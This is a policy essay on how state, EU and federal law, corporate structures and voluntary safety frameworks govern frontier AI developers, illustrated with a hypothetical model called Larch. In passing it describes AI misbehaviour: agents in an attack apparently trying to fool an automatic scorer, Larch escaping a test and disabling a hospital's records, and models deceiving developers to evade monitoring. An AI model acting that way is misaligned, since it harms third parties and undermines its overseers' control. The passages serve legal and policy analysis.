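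Halden's summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services are quarterly by default, but it can switch to another "reasonable schedule" by notifying the office in writing. New York and Illinois require the agency to agree to the change. The summaries are confidential, and SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. The public might therefore learn nothing specific about Larch until the report that accompanies its release on 1 July, and there would be no such report if Halden never released it.

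It is reasonable to keep details confidential if they would help a thief. But the public must then trust the office to read the summaries and notice problems, and the law gives the office no power to stop Halden from using Larch.

The duty to report incidents is narrower than it sounds. SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury;
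- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

If a foreign government copied Larch's weights in May, Halden would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident unless somebody was hurt. Halden would have to report Larch disabling the hospital's records if a patient was injured as a result, but probably not if the hospital only lost money. OpenAI could similarly argue that the attack on Hugging Face fell outside the definition. The attack injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, and METR found that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, not people. New York and Illinois use the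 same four categories, so their shorter deadlines would not have helped.

The EU's code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, even if no one is injured.

### Protection for employees who report dangers

Officials see only what Halden sends them, so they may depend on its employees to learn what it left out. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report is true, but does not have to be right. The danger need not involve a violation, so the law protects a Halden employee who warns that the company's framework is bad, even if the company follows it fully.

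The special whistleblower protection applies only to covered employees, who are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who builds Larch's coding tools and sees Larch escape from a test may not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law would still protect a report that Halden had broken the law. The special protection covers reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate, but not reports to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR.

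If Halden fires a covered employee who then sues, the employee must show that their report probably contributed to the decision. Halden must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. The court can order Halden to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and can make it pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins.

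Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They must update the employee monthly on their response and share reports quarterly with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. California's SB 53 contains nearly identical requirements, plus rules on proof and legal fees that have no equivalent in the Illinois act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) nevertheless describes this system as an Illinois improvement on California's law. The law firm correctly notes that New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

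### Does the EU act reach models that stay inside the company?

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to companies that place a model on the market. Article 3 defines this as first supplying the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. As of May, Halden has not supplied Larch to anyone. Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. On this reading, the act does not yet apply to Larch and would never apply to a model Halden kept for itself.

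Kwon and Casper base their argument for a broader reading on another trigger, "putting into service", which includes supplying an AI system for one's "own use" in the EU. Larch and its coding tools together probably count as a system, and if Halden has an office in Dublin, engineers there may be using it. But the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply to models, not systems. The strictest duties for systems depend on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, which generally don't include writing code. So even if this argument succeeded, it might not add much to Halden's duties.

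A better argument rests on Recital 97, whose exemption for internal models does not cover those essential to a product or service for others. This implies that some internal use counts as placing a model on the market. If Halden needs Larch to run the software behind its older chatbot, for example, the chatbot's customers depend on Larch without using it directly. Halden's lawyers would reply that recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot create duties that its articles leave out.

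The dispute matters less if Halden plans to release Larch in the EU. Article 55 requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. Article 52 requires them to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the compute threshold, which could happen during training. The biggest gap is for models that developers never intend to release.

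### Must the precautions be adequate?

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the state laws "do not guarantee that frameworks meet a standard of adequacy". People sometimes make the stronger claim that no law requires developers to take adequate precautions, only to have a policy and follow it.

The text of the state laws mostly supports the group. Suppose Halden promises in its framework to restrict access within an hour if Larch could help a novice make a biological weapon. A rival promises in its own framework that its managers will discuss the same situation at their next quarterly meeting. Both companies have described how they respond to a dangerous capability, so both comply if they do what they promised. Halden could also switch to the rival's rule, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

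The laws define a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, so a court might decide that a document that does nothing to mitigate them is not a framework. The laws also prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage these risks. But a weak framework would probably be legal if the developer were honest about its weakness.

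*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended "trust but verify", including independent checks on companies' claims. California's legislature praised the report's principles but did not require audits. Illinois does, and it forbids the developer and auditor to have a financial interest in each other or to tie the auditor's pay to the result. However, the auditor checks whether Halden complies with the law and its own framework, not whether the framework is good enough, so the rival's quarterly meeting could also pass an audit.

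New York nearly went further. The version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to implement "appropriate safeguards" and barred them from deploying a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined "deploy" to include the developer's own use, with exceptions for purposes such as training and evaluating the model. Halden would therefore have needed adequate safeguards by 10 May, when Larch started writing the company's code, rather than by 1 July. Penalties would have been up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

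New York's governor negotiated changes to the RAISE Act before signing it in December 2025, and signed the replacement text in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The replacement dropped the ban on unreasonable risk and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. But it is broader in one respect, because it also removed language limiting developers' responsibility for harm that other people cause with a model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

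In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires companies whose models pose systemic risk to mitigate that risk and ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for those models. Under the code of practice, a developer may continue developing or using such a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. The developer proposes the criteria, but the European Commission can challenge them. Negligence law also requires reasonable precautions, although courts usually enforce it only after somebody is hurt.

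### What the federal government did in 2026

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier models, but the executive branch has intervened several times. Mollenkamp reported in CQ-Roll Call in early June that President Trump had signed an order to establish voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the framework would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and the order says it does not create a licence requirement.

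On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare concludes this amounts to a licensing system in practice. Americans for Responsible Innovation says the administration regularly prevents releases based on "unspecified criteria".

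The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has also been investigating possible violations of consumer protection law and has asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later in October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. A subpoena requires a company to provide evidence, but does not mean the company has broken the law.

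These interventions rest on different powers:

| Action | Basis | Could it reach a model that Halden never releases? |
|---|---|---|
| Review before release | Voluntary cooperation under the June order | Not as a review tied to release |
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models | Export controls | Possibly, if foreign staff or offices have access |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | A government request | Only if Halden agreed to a similar request |
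| FTC investigation | The ban on unfair or deceptive business practices | Partly, through what Halden tells or does to consumers |

The FTC's power is the closest to product law, but the agency can still use it to investigate a company's internal work. If Halden told customers that it always tested its agents in isolation, but Larch had open internet access, the claim might be deceptive even though customers had never used Larch. The FTC has also treated careless data security as an unfair practice when it exposed consumers to harm. The agency would have more difficulty acting on behalf of the hospital, which bought nothing from Halden and relied on none of its statements.

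Export controls depend on who receives a technology, so they can apply without a sale. US law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign employee in California as an export. The government could therefore try to restrict access to Larch in May, but this would be a poor way to protect the hospital, because limiting foreigners' access does nothing to contain an agent that American engineers are running.

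These actions show that officials can stop a release quickly, which supporters of government control might welcome. But those supporters also want published criteria and a right of appeal, and a company can't easily appeal an informal request. Halden would also struggle to prepare for a review without knowing its standards.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has proposed a more formal process in a confidential draft of a federal bill, which Politico obtained in October 2026 and TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) summarises. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models. An evaluator that found a sufficiently serious danger would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The department would then take its evidence to a federal judge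 in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the release.

The government could block a model only if the model might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause at least $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

The joke is a little unfair. Every numerical threshold has cases just below it, and this one limits only the power to block a model. A threshold for such a drastic power should arguably be high, and SB 53 uses nearly the same figures. There are better objections:

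- **The figures measure the size of a disaster, not its likelihood.** Suppose Larch's successor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. The expected number of deaths is 100, but a judge might not consider such an unlikely disaster a reason to block the model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) describes the test as whether the model would "imminently" risk the harm, which would make it harder still to act early.
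- **Many small harms may not count.** SB 53 requires the deaths or damage to come from a single incident. If criminals used Larch for 100,000 separate frauds of $20,000 each, the losses would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold. Anthropic's bill would have the same gap if it copied this condition.
- **Smaller accidents can be warnings.** None of the known break-ins by OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Google's models in 2026 caused harm on this scale. An evaluator would have to argue that a similar failure could be catastrophic next time.

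The draft would also prevent any other federal department or agency from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. This would protect developers from improvised interventions like the one in June. Requiring a judge's approval would make it harder for an administration to punish a company it dislikes. These limits would also benefit Anthropic, which has already had to withdraw two models. If the evaluators missed a danger in Larch and another agency found it, that agency would have to persuade Commerce to go to court.

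### Bills that would cover training or internal use

The most detailed bill before Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its sponsors, led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced it on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as awaiting committee action.

The bill would add much of what Americans for Responsible Innovation says state law lacks. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. At least every six months, licensed private assessors would judge whether the largest developers' precautions were adequate. The assessments would cover internal use as well as releases. These rules would apply to companies that, over the previous three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

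It defines adequate precautions as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This would allow a large risk if the expected benefits were larger, whereas Britain's HSE sets a ceiling on risk that an industrial operator can't exceed, however much other people benefit. Halden's assessor would also need to estimate the benefits and the risk of a model that nobody had yet used outside the company.

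The enforcement is weaker than the definition suggests. If the assessor found Halden's precautions inadequate, Halden would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about them. Under this part of the bill, developers could be fined for failures such as not hiring an assessor, denying it access or misreporting the response, but not for having inadequate precautions. However, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". Unlike Anthropic's draft, the bill would let the Secretary do this without first persuading a judge.

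The FRONTIER Act would also require a developer to report losing control of a model or unauthorised access to the model's weights, even if nobody was hurt. Halden would have 72 hours to report from when it had good reason to believe either had happened. This requirement would cover a theft of Larch's weights in May, and probably Larch's attack on the hospital.

Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would override state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. An earlier draft from the same sponsors would have blocked, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use or deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Under that draft, states could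 still have protected Larch's customers but would have lost much of their power to regulate how Halden trained Larch.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much stricter bill, which TechSpot reports would ban superintelligence and punish developers who ignored the rules with up to 20 years in prison. Under the FRONTIER Act, Halden could generally build new models if it met conditions such as registering with the Commerce Department, but Sanders's ban would presumably stop it from building a superintelligent one at all.

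## Whether a company's legal structure can bind it to the public

Unless Congress passes one of these bills, Halden's board will make most of the important decisions about Larch's successor. Two developers have tried to make their boards answer to more than investors. OpenAI put a nonprofit foundation in charge of its business, and Anthropic lets an independent trust choose most of its directors. How much these arrangements add depends on what duties directors would have without them.

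### What directors owe by default

Under Delaware law, which governs both companies, directors owe the company and its shareholders fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act loyally and carefully on their behalf. If Halden were an ordinary Delaware company, its directors would owe no such duty to the hospital that Larch attacked. The hospital could sue Halden for negligence, but it couldn't complain that the directors had ignored its interests.

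The economist Milton Friedman defended this arrangement in *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits* (1970), arguing that executives work for the shareholders. In his view, an executive who spends the shareholders' money to cut pollution by more than the law requires is therefore taxing them and deciding how to spend the tax, which is a job for elected officials. Karpf makes a similar point about Amodei but wants far more regulation than Friedman did.

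Supporters of the stakeholder view, such as the philosopher Edward Freeman, reply that a company also depends on its workers, customers and neighbours, and that managers should serve them too. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales gave a reply in 2017 that fits AI better. They argued that Friedman's argument works if shareholders can use their profits to repair the harm themselves, but that some harms cost much more to repair than to prevent. Halden's shareholders, for example, could not undo a pandemic with their dividends. Friedman also assumed that governments had set reasonable rules for business, and they have set few for Larch's successor.

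The law gives directors more freedom than Friedman's essay might suggest. Under the business judgment rule, courts rarely overturn a decision that directors made carefully, honestly and without a conflict of interest. Halden's board could delay a model for six months and explain that a disaster would ruin the company. It would be in legal trouble mainly if it said that it was willing to harm shareholders by delaying. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence at Craigslist because the directors had adopted it to protect the site's public-service culture, not shareholder value.

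Directors must also make a good-faith effort to find out whether the company is breaking the law. This duty takes its name from *Caremark* (1996), a case about illegal payments to doctors. Directors breach it if they set up no system for reporting problems, or if they consciously ignore its warnings. The judge in *Caremark* called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. Some claims do proceed. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court allowed one against the directors of Blue Bell, whose contaminated ice cream had killed three people, because the board had no procedure for monitoring food safety.

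The *Caremark* duty probably doesn't extend to lawful harm. Russian hackers broke into the software company SolarWinds and used one of its updates to reach as many as 18,000 customers. Shareholders sued the directors for neglecting cybersecurity. A Delaware judge dismissed the case in 2022, mainly because the shareholders had not shown that the directors let the company break any law. The judge could imagine an extreme case that might succeed even without a legal violation.

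SB 53 may therefore matter more than its $1 million penalties suggest. Because the act makes Halden's safety framework binding, the directors need some way to find out whether the company follows it. But only shareholders could sue the directors for not having one, and any damages would go to Halden.

### Public benefit corporations

The Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2026) requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests, a public benefit named in the company's charter, and "the best interests of those materially affected by the corporation's conduct". If Halden were a public benefit corporation, the hospital would be one of those affected.

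The hospital still couldn't sue the directors for balancing badly. Under the same section, a person's interest in the public benefit does not create a duty for directors to that person. Only shareholders can enforce the balancing requirement, and the Delaware Code's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023) requires them to own, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, the minimum is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

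For a large developer, that exception makes an enormous difference. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, so 2% of it was worth roughly $19 billion. It then sold shares to the public at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026). At that price a shareholder needs about 24,100 shares to sue:

$2,000,000 ÷ $83 ≈ 24,100.

A safety charity with a rich donor could now buy the right to sue, but it would probably lose. Delaware law treats a balancing decision as satisfactory if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that at least some people of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Owning shares in the company usually doesn't count as a conflict. Suppose Halden's directors read the test results and decide that $8 billion in revenue outweighs a small risk to the public. Some sensible people would agree, so the decision would stand, as would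 a decision to delay.

The form also frees directors from some of the usual demands of shareholders. The board of an ordinary Delaware company generally has to seek the best price when it sells control of the company. The law firm Cooley (2026) reports that a Delaware court, in a case about the student lender MPower Financing, has held that this rule doesn't apply to public benefit corporations. The ruling was the first written decision on what directors of such a company owe shareholders in a sale. The form therefore gives useful protection to a board that wants to put safety first, but does little to change how other boards act.

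### OpenAI's duty to humanity

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its 2018 charter states that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Taken literally, this would mean that OpenAI owes the hospital, and everyone else, a fiduciary duty that an ordinary company does not owe them under Delaware law. Humanity can't go to court to enforce that duty, but Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit under state law, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Enforcement therefore depends largely on an official elected by Delaware's voters. California's attorney general has a similar role because OpenAI holds charitable assets there.

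Both officials used this power when OpenAI restructured. OpenAI had originally proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. After they objected, it settled on a plan under which the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would control a new public benefit corporation. The attorneys general agreed in October 2025 not to oppose this plan, on conditions that appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and Delaware's announcement:

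- The foundation alone appoints the directors of the business, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security issues, those directors may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the board of the business.
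- OpenAI gives California at least 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change in its control of the business or in the mission.

The second condition is much stronger than the balancing duty in Delaware's statute because it removes profit from the balance. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had urged the attorneys general to block the restructuring, counted that condition and the committee's powers as "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

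The memorandum doesn't define what counts as a safety and security issue. Releasing a model with known dangers clearly is one, but OpenAI might treat a decision to give the safety team less computing power as a budgeting matter. The committee's powers over unreleased models are less explicit than its power over releases. It can require "mitigation measures", up to and including halting a release, and it oversees safety practices in both development and deployment. It is also to get an "effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety, through a separate contract. A broad reading of these terms would let the committee stop a training run or an internal deployment, but a narrow one would let OpenAI's engineers keep using a model that the committee had kept from customers.

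The conditions let all but two of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business they supervise. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on putting the mission first, which outside lawyers and the business's own chief compliance officer provide. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

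OpenAI's agreement with California is easier to enforce than most corporate promises. California can take disputes to a San Francisco court, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's consent. OpenAI's senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. But the attorneys general can agree to loosen the terms. One expert told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might ask them to if the structure made it hard to list its shares at a good price. The same expert thought it mattered little that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, because the foundation still had its safety duties and vetoes.

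Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued OpenAI and Altman for $150 billion over the company's shift away from its original nonprofit form, and a jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The result is a setback for anyone who hoped private lawsuits would hold OpenAI to its mission. The verdict is little evidence of whether OpenAI has served humanity well, because Musk sued as someone with a personal history with the company. Most people have no such history, so an attorney general would still have to bring their case.

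### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic has always been a public benefit corporation, and its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its lawyers added the Long-Term Benefit Trust to make that purpose more binding. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the aim as committing the company to safety while still allowing investors to profit.

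The trust uses a special share to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. It has places for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. They appoint their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, under Anthropic's listing documents, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Swiss version of a Wall Street Journal report, states that the trust can stop some company decisions. Both could be true if its veto covers only a few major matters.

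A right to elect a majority of directors means little if nobody uses it. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that in early October one of the trust's four seats was empty, leaving three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. The chief executive, Amodei, had the deciding vote in a tie, so he and the other two shareholder-elected directors could have outvoted the trust's directors.

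Critics have worried for longer about how others might override the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that shareholders could apparently change or abolish it, and that Anthropic had not published the details. After examining a charter that gave shareholders no way to do this without the trust's consent, loops inferred that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

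Anthropic completed its listing on 20 November 2026. Its *Form S-1* (2026) explains that it first gave a single new share to a company owned by its seven co-founders. That share has no claim on profits but carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the share was meant to insulate Anthropic from outside shareholders, and that the company's leaders had never had extra votes before.

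The listing gave the most power to Anthropic's founders, not to Wall Street. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, but *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that their shares carry no general voting rights. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if employees join them, since employees hold a separate class of shares that votes on certain matters. If so, the trust has authority only as long as the founders and employees it is meant to check don't unite against it. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but regards it as a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety.

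One argument for trusting the founders with these votes is that they started Anthropic because they were worried about AI, and outside shareholders would probably have pressed harder for profit. If the founders can't reach a majority among themselves, their votes generally follow those of the ordinary shares, so a divided group can't block everything. But shielding the founders from investors helps the public only if the founders make good decisions.

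The listing also affects how long Anthropic can afford to delay a major model. Zinner reports that the company will keep about $117 billion from the sale, and that about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments, mostly for computing, falls due in the year from the end of September. A long delay could have made those bills hard to pay without the new money. Anthropic could now afford to wait for a while, though it would still be committed to computing capacity it ordered in the expectation of growth.

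### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI have nothing like OpenAI's foundation or Anthropic's trust. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of votes at Google's parent company, Alphabet, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta and Musk does at SpaceXAI. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic's new shares to such arrangements. However, Anthropic's founders can't elect most of the board by themselves.

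Founder control can protect the public if the founder is cautious. Other shareholders can't vote Zuckerberg out, so he could delay a model for a year despite their complaints, or release it early even if they all objected. The public's protection therefore depends on one person's judgement, which no trustee or foundation has the job of questioning.

SpaceXAI's history also shows how easily a company can give up a public purpose. The company behind Grok, then called xAI, was a Nevada public benefit corporation until it dropped the status in 2024. Delaware's default rule lets a company drop the status if its board and a majority of shareholder votes approve. OpenAI, however, would need the foundation's written consent to change its mission, and California would have at least 21 days to object.

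### Altman's dismissal in 2023

The hardest test of OpenAI's structure came before the attorneys general strengthened it. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal right to do this, and Microsoft and the other investors had no vote. Yet four days later Altman was on his way back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) attributes the reversal to an employee revolt and pressure from investors.

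The staff revolt at OpenAI succeeded without a court overruling the board, because Microsoft had offered the employees jobs. More than 700 of about 770 threatened to leave. If they had left, the directors would have kept control of an organisation that could no longer build models, while its former staff built them at Microsoft, where no nonprofit would oversee them.

The episode is weaker evidence about safety than people sometimes assume. A later review by the law firm WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and, according to OpenAI's summary, not to worries about product safety. The directors gave employees almost no explanation. If they had described a specific danger in a specific model, some staff might have sided with them. The episode does show that a board needs the cooperation of people who can leave, which no charter can provide.

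The 2025 conditions partly address this problem. A committee that can halt a single release can oppose a decision without dismissing the chief executive and putting the whole company at risk. Staff are less likely to resign over a two-month delay than over the loss of a popular leader.

### The three researchers in 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It added that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

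The researchers believe OpenAI punished them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face incident, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI models can still be monitored, and the three say he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They warned OpenAI's safety oversight groups in writing that the way the company had talked about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

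Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't described what the researchers shared. A company needs to protect confidential information, and a sincere concern for safety doesn't entitle an employee to disclose whatever seems useful. But a developer that wanted to silence a critic could give the same explanation.

The case also tests the 2025 conditions in a way their drafters may not have expected. If dismissing people who work with an outside investigator is a safety issue, OpenAI's directors had to consider only the mission in any decision they made about it, but that rule doesn't apply if it is an ordinary staffing matter. The memorandum doesn't settle which it is. The Safety and Security Committee could help by examining the evidence and publishing a conclusion, even if it had to leave out sensitive details. Whistleblower laws might also protect the researchers, but those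 laws protect employees regardless of who controls the company.

### One six-month delay under four structures

Suppose Larch's successor is ready in March 2028 and would bring in $8 billion over the next six months. In one case, Halden's board wants to hold it back until September for more testing. In the other, the board wants to release it immediately and someone else wants the delay.

| Halden's structure | The board wants to delay. Who can stop it? | The board wants to release. Who can force a delay? |
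|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company with many shareholders | Shareholders, by electing new directors | Shareholders, in the same way |
| Company with a controlling founder, like Meta | The founder, by replacing directors | The founder, in the same way |
| Like OpenAI | The foundation, by replacing directors | The foundation's safety committee, by halting the release, or the foundation, by replacing directors |
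| Like Anthropic | The trust, by replacing its four directors, or perhaps the founders and employees, by overruling the trust first | The trust, by replacing its four directors |

A shareholder who sued over the lost $8 billion would probably fail under all four structures. Under the first two, the board could say testing protects the company's long-term value. Anthropic's directors could add that they were balancing profit against the public benefit, and OpenAI's could add that they were not allowed to consider profit on a safety issue. The law therefore does little to stop a board from being cautious. Directors who say their duty to shareholders forces them to release a dangerous model are usually exaggerating.

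Forcing a delay on a board that doesn't want one is much harder. Dispersed shareholders might need months to elect new directors, and by then customers would have the model. Anthropic's trustees could act sooner, but they would have to learn about the danger, agree on it, find replacements and hope that the new directors voted for the delay. OpenAI's committee can act directly, which makes it the strongest of these checks on paper, but the foundation's board can change the committee's authority after notifying the attorneys general.

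The table doesn't include the hospital, Halden's other customers, or the farmer in Malawi who shares the risk from superintelligence. In OpenAI's case, the attorneys general can sue on their behalf if the company breaks its conditions, but can't order a delay just because they would have weighed the risks differently. Under all four structures, Halden can use the model internally during the six months unless whoever orders the delay also forbids that.

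### Evidence that a structure binds

The best evidence that a legal structure can bind a company would be a case where the supervising body overruled management on safety, at great financial cost to the company, and the decision stood. For example, OpenAI's committee might halt a release that executives had approved, or Anthropic's trustees might replace a director over the founders' objections. The 2023 dismissal met part of this test because the board overruled management, but the decision lasted only four days.

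Decisions that management makes voluntarily are weaker evidence that the structure binds the company. The executives behind OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's six-week delay might have made the same choices at a company with no foundation or trust. To credit the structure, one would need to know whether the committee or the trustees asked for these decisions and what would have happened if management had refused.

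A lack of open conflict is also ambiguous. Executives may avoid proposing reckless releases because they know the committee would block them, or the committee may approve whatever it sees. OpenAI could help outsiders tell the difference by publishing how many releases the committee has reviewed, how often it has required changes, and whether it has ever stopped a training run or an internal deployment. Anthropic could publish the full terms under which anyone can override the trust and how long it leaves the trust's board seats empty.

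## Whether voluntary safety commitments have held

A trustee or board committee that wants to delay a model usually has to judge it against the company's own safety framework. Some laws now require large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but each company still writes its own and can change it. The frameworks therefore protect the public only if companies keep their promises when doing so becomes expensive.

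### How a safety framework works

A typical framework has four parts. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies them to hacking as follows:

- **A capability threshold.** A model reaches the "Critical" level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A lower level, "High", covers models that make existing kinds of attack much easier to scale.
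- **A test.** Staff run automated tests, and may add longer studies by experts. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide.
- **A precaution.** A High model needs safeguards against misuse before release. A Critical model also needs safeguards while OpenAI is still developing it.
- **A promise to halt.** OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, so the framework says to "halt further development" until it has.

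Conditions for halting work are the least common part of AI developers' safety frameworks. Of the 12 frameworks that METR had compared by December 2025, all included precautions for release and 11 included security for model weights. Nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development.

The frameworks also differ in what they require before release:

| | Training and internal use | Release |
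|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025) | Security controls at High; safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with High hacking ability; further safeguards during development at Critical | Safeguards against misuse at High |
| Google DeepMind (2026) | Security for weights; a review of "high-risk" internal use if a model might evade oversight or greatly speed up AI research | The same review, plus safeguards against misuse |
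| Anthropic (2026) | Published analysis of internal models that significantly add to the risk of sabotage or automated research | Published analysis of significantly more capable models; safeguards against misuse |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment, because Google thinks that background checks and access limits deal with misuse by employees. If Halden copied this framework, it would have to protect Larch's weights in May, but would not need filters to stop an engineer from getting Larch's help with a weapon.

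### The White House and Seoul pledges

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight promises to the White House, and nine more companies joined later. The promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and the others then on the market. Most of the eight concerned products or research, including promises to test models before release and report their limitations, but one committed the companies to protecting unreleased model weights, including from insiders.

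The Seoul commitments of May 2024 covered much more of a model's life cycle. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. They promised to assess the risks of frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Each also agreed to publish a framework by February 2025 that set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below its threshold. A UK government paper had recommended in 2023 that companies be similarly prepared to pause.

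Ten months after the deadline for publishing a safety framework, METR counted 12, which leaves eight signatories of the Seoul pledge without one. Google did publish a framework, but Time reported in August 2025 that 60 British parliamentarians had accused it of breaking the pledge because it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published safety details only weeks later. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

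### What the scores measure

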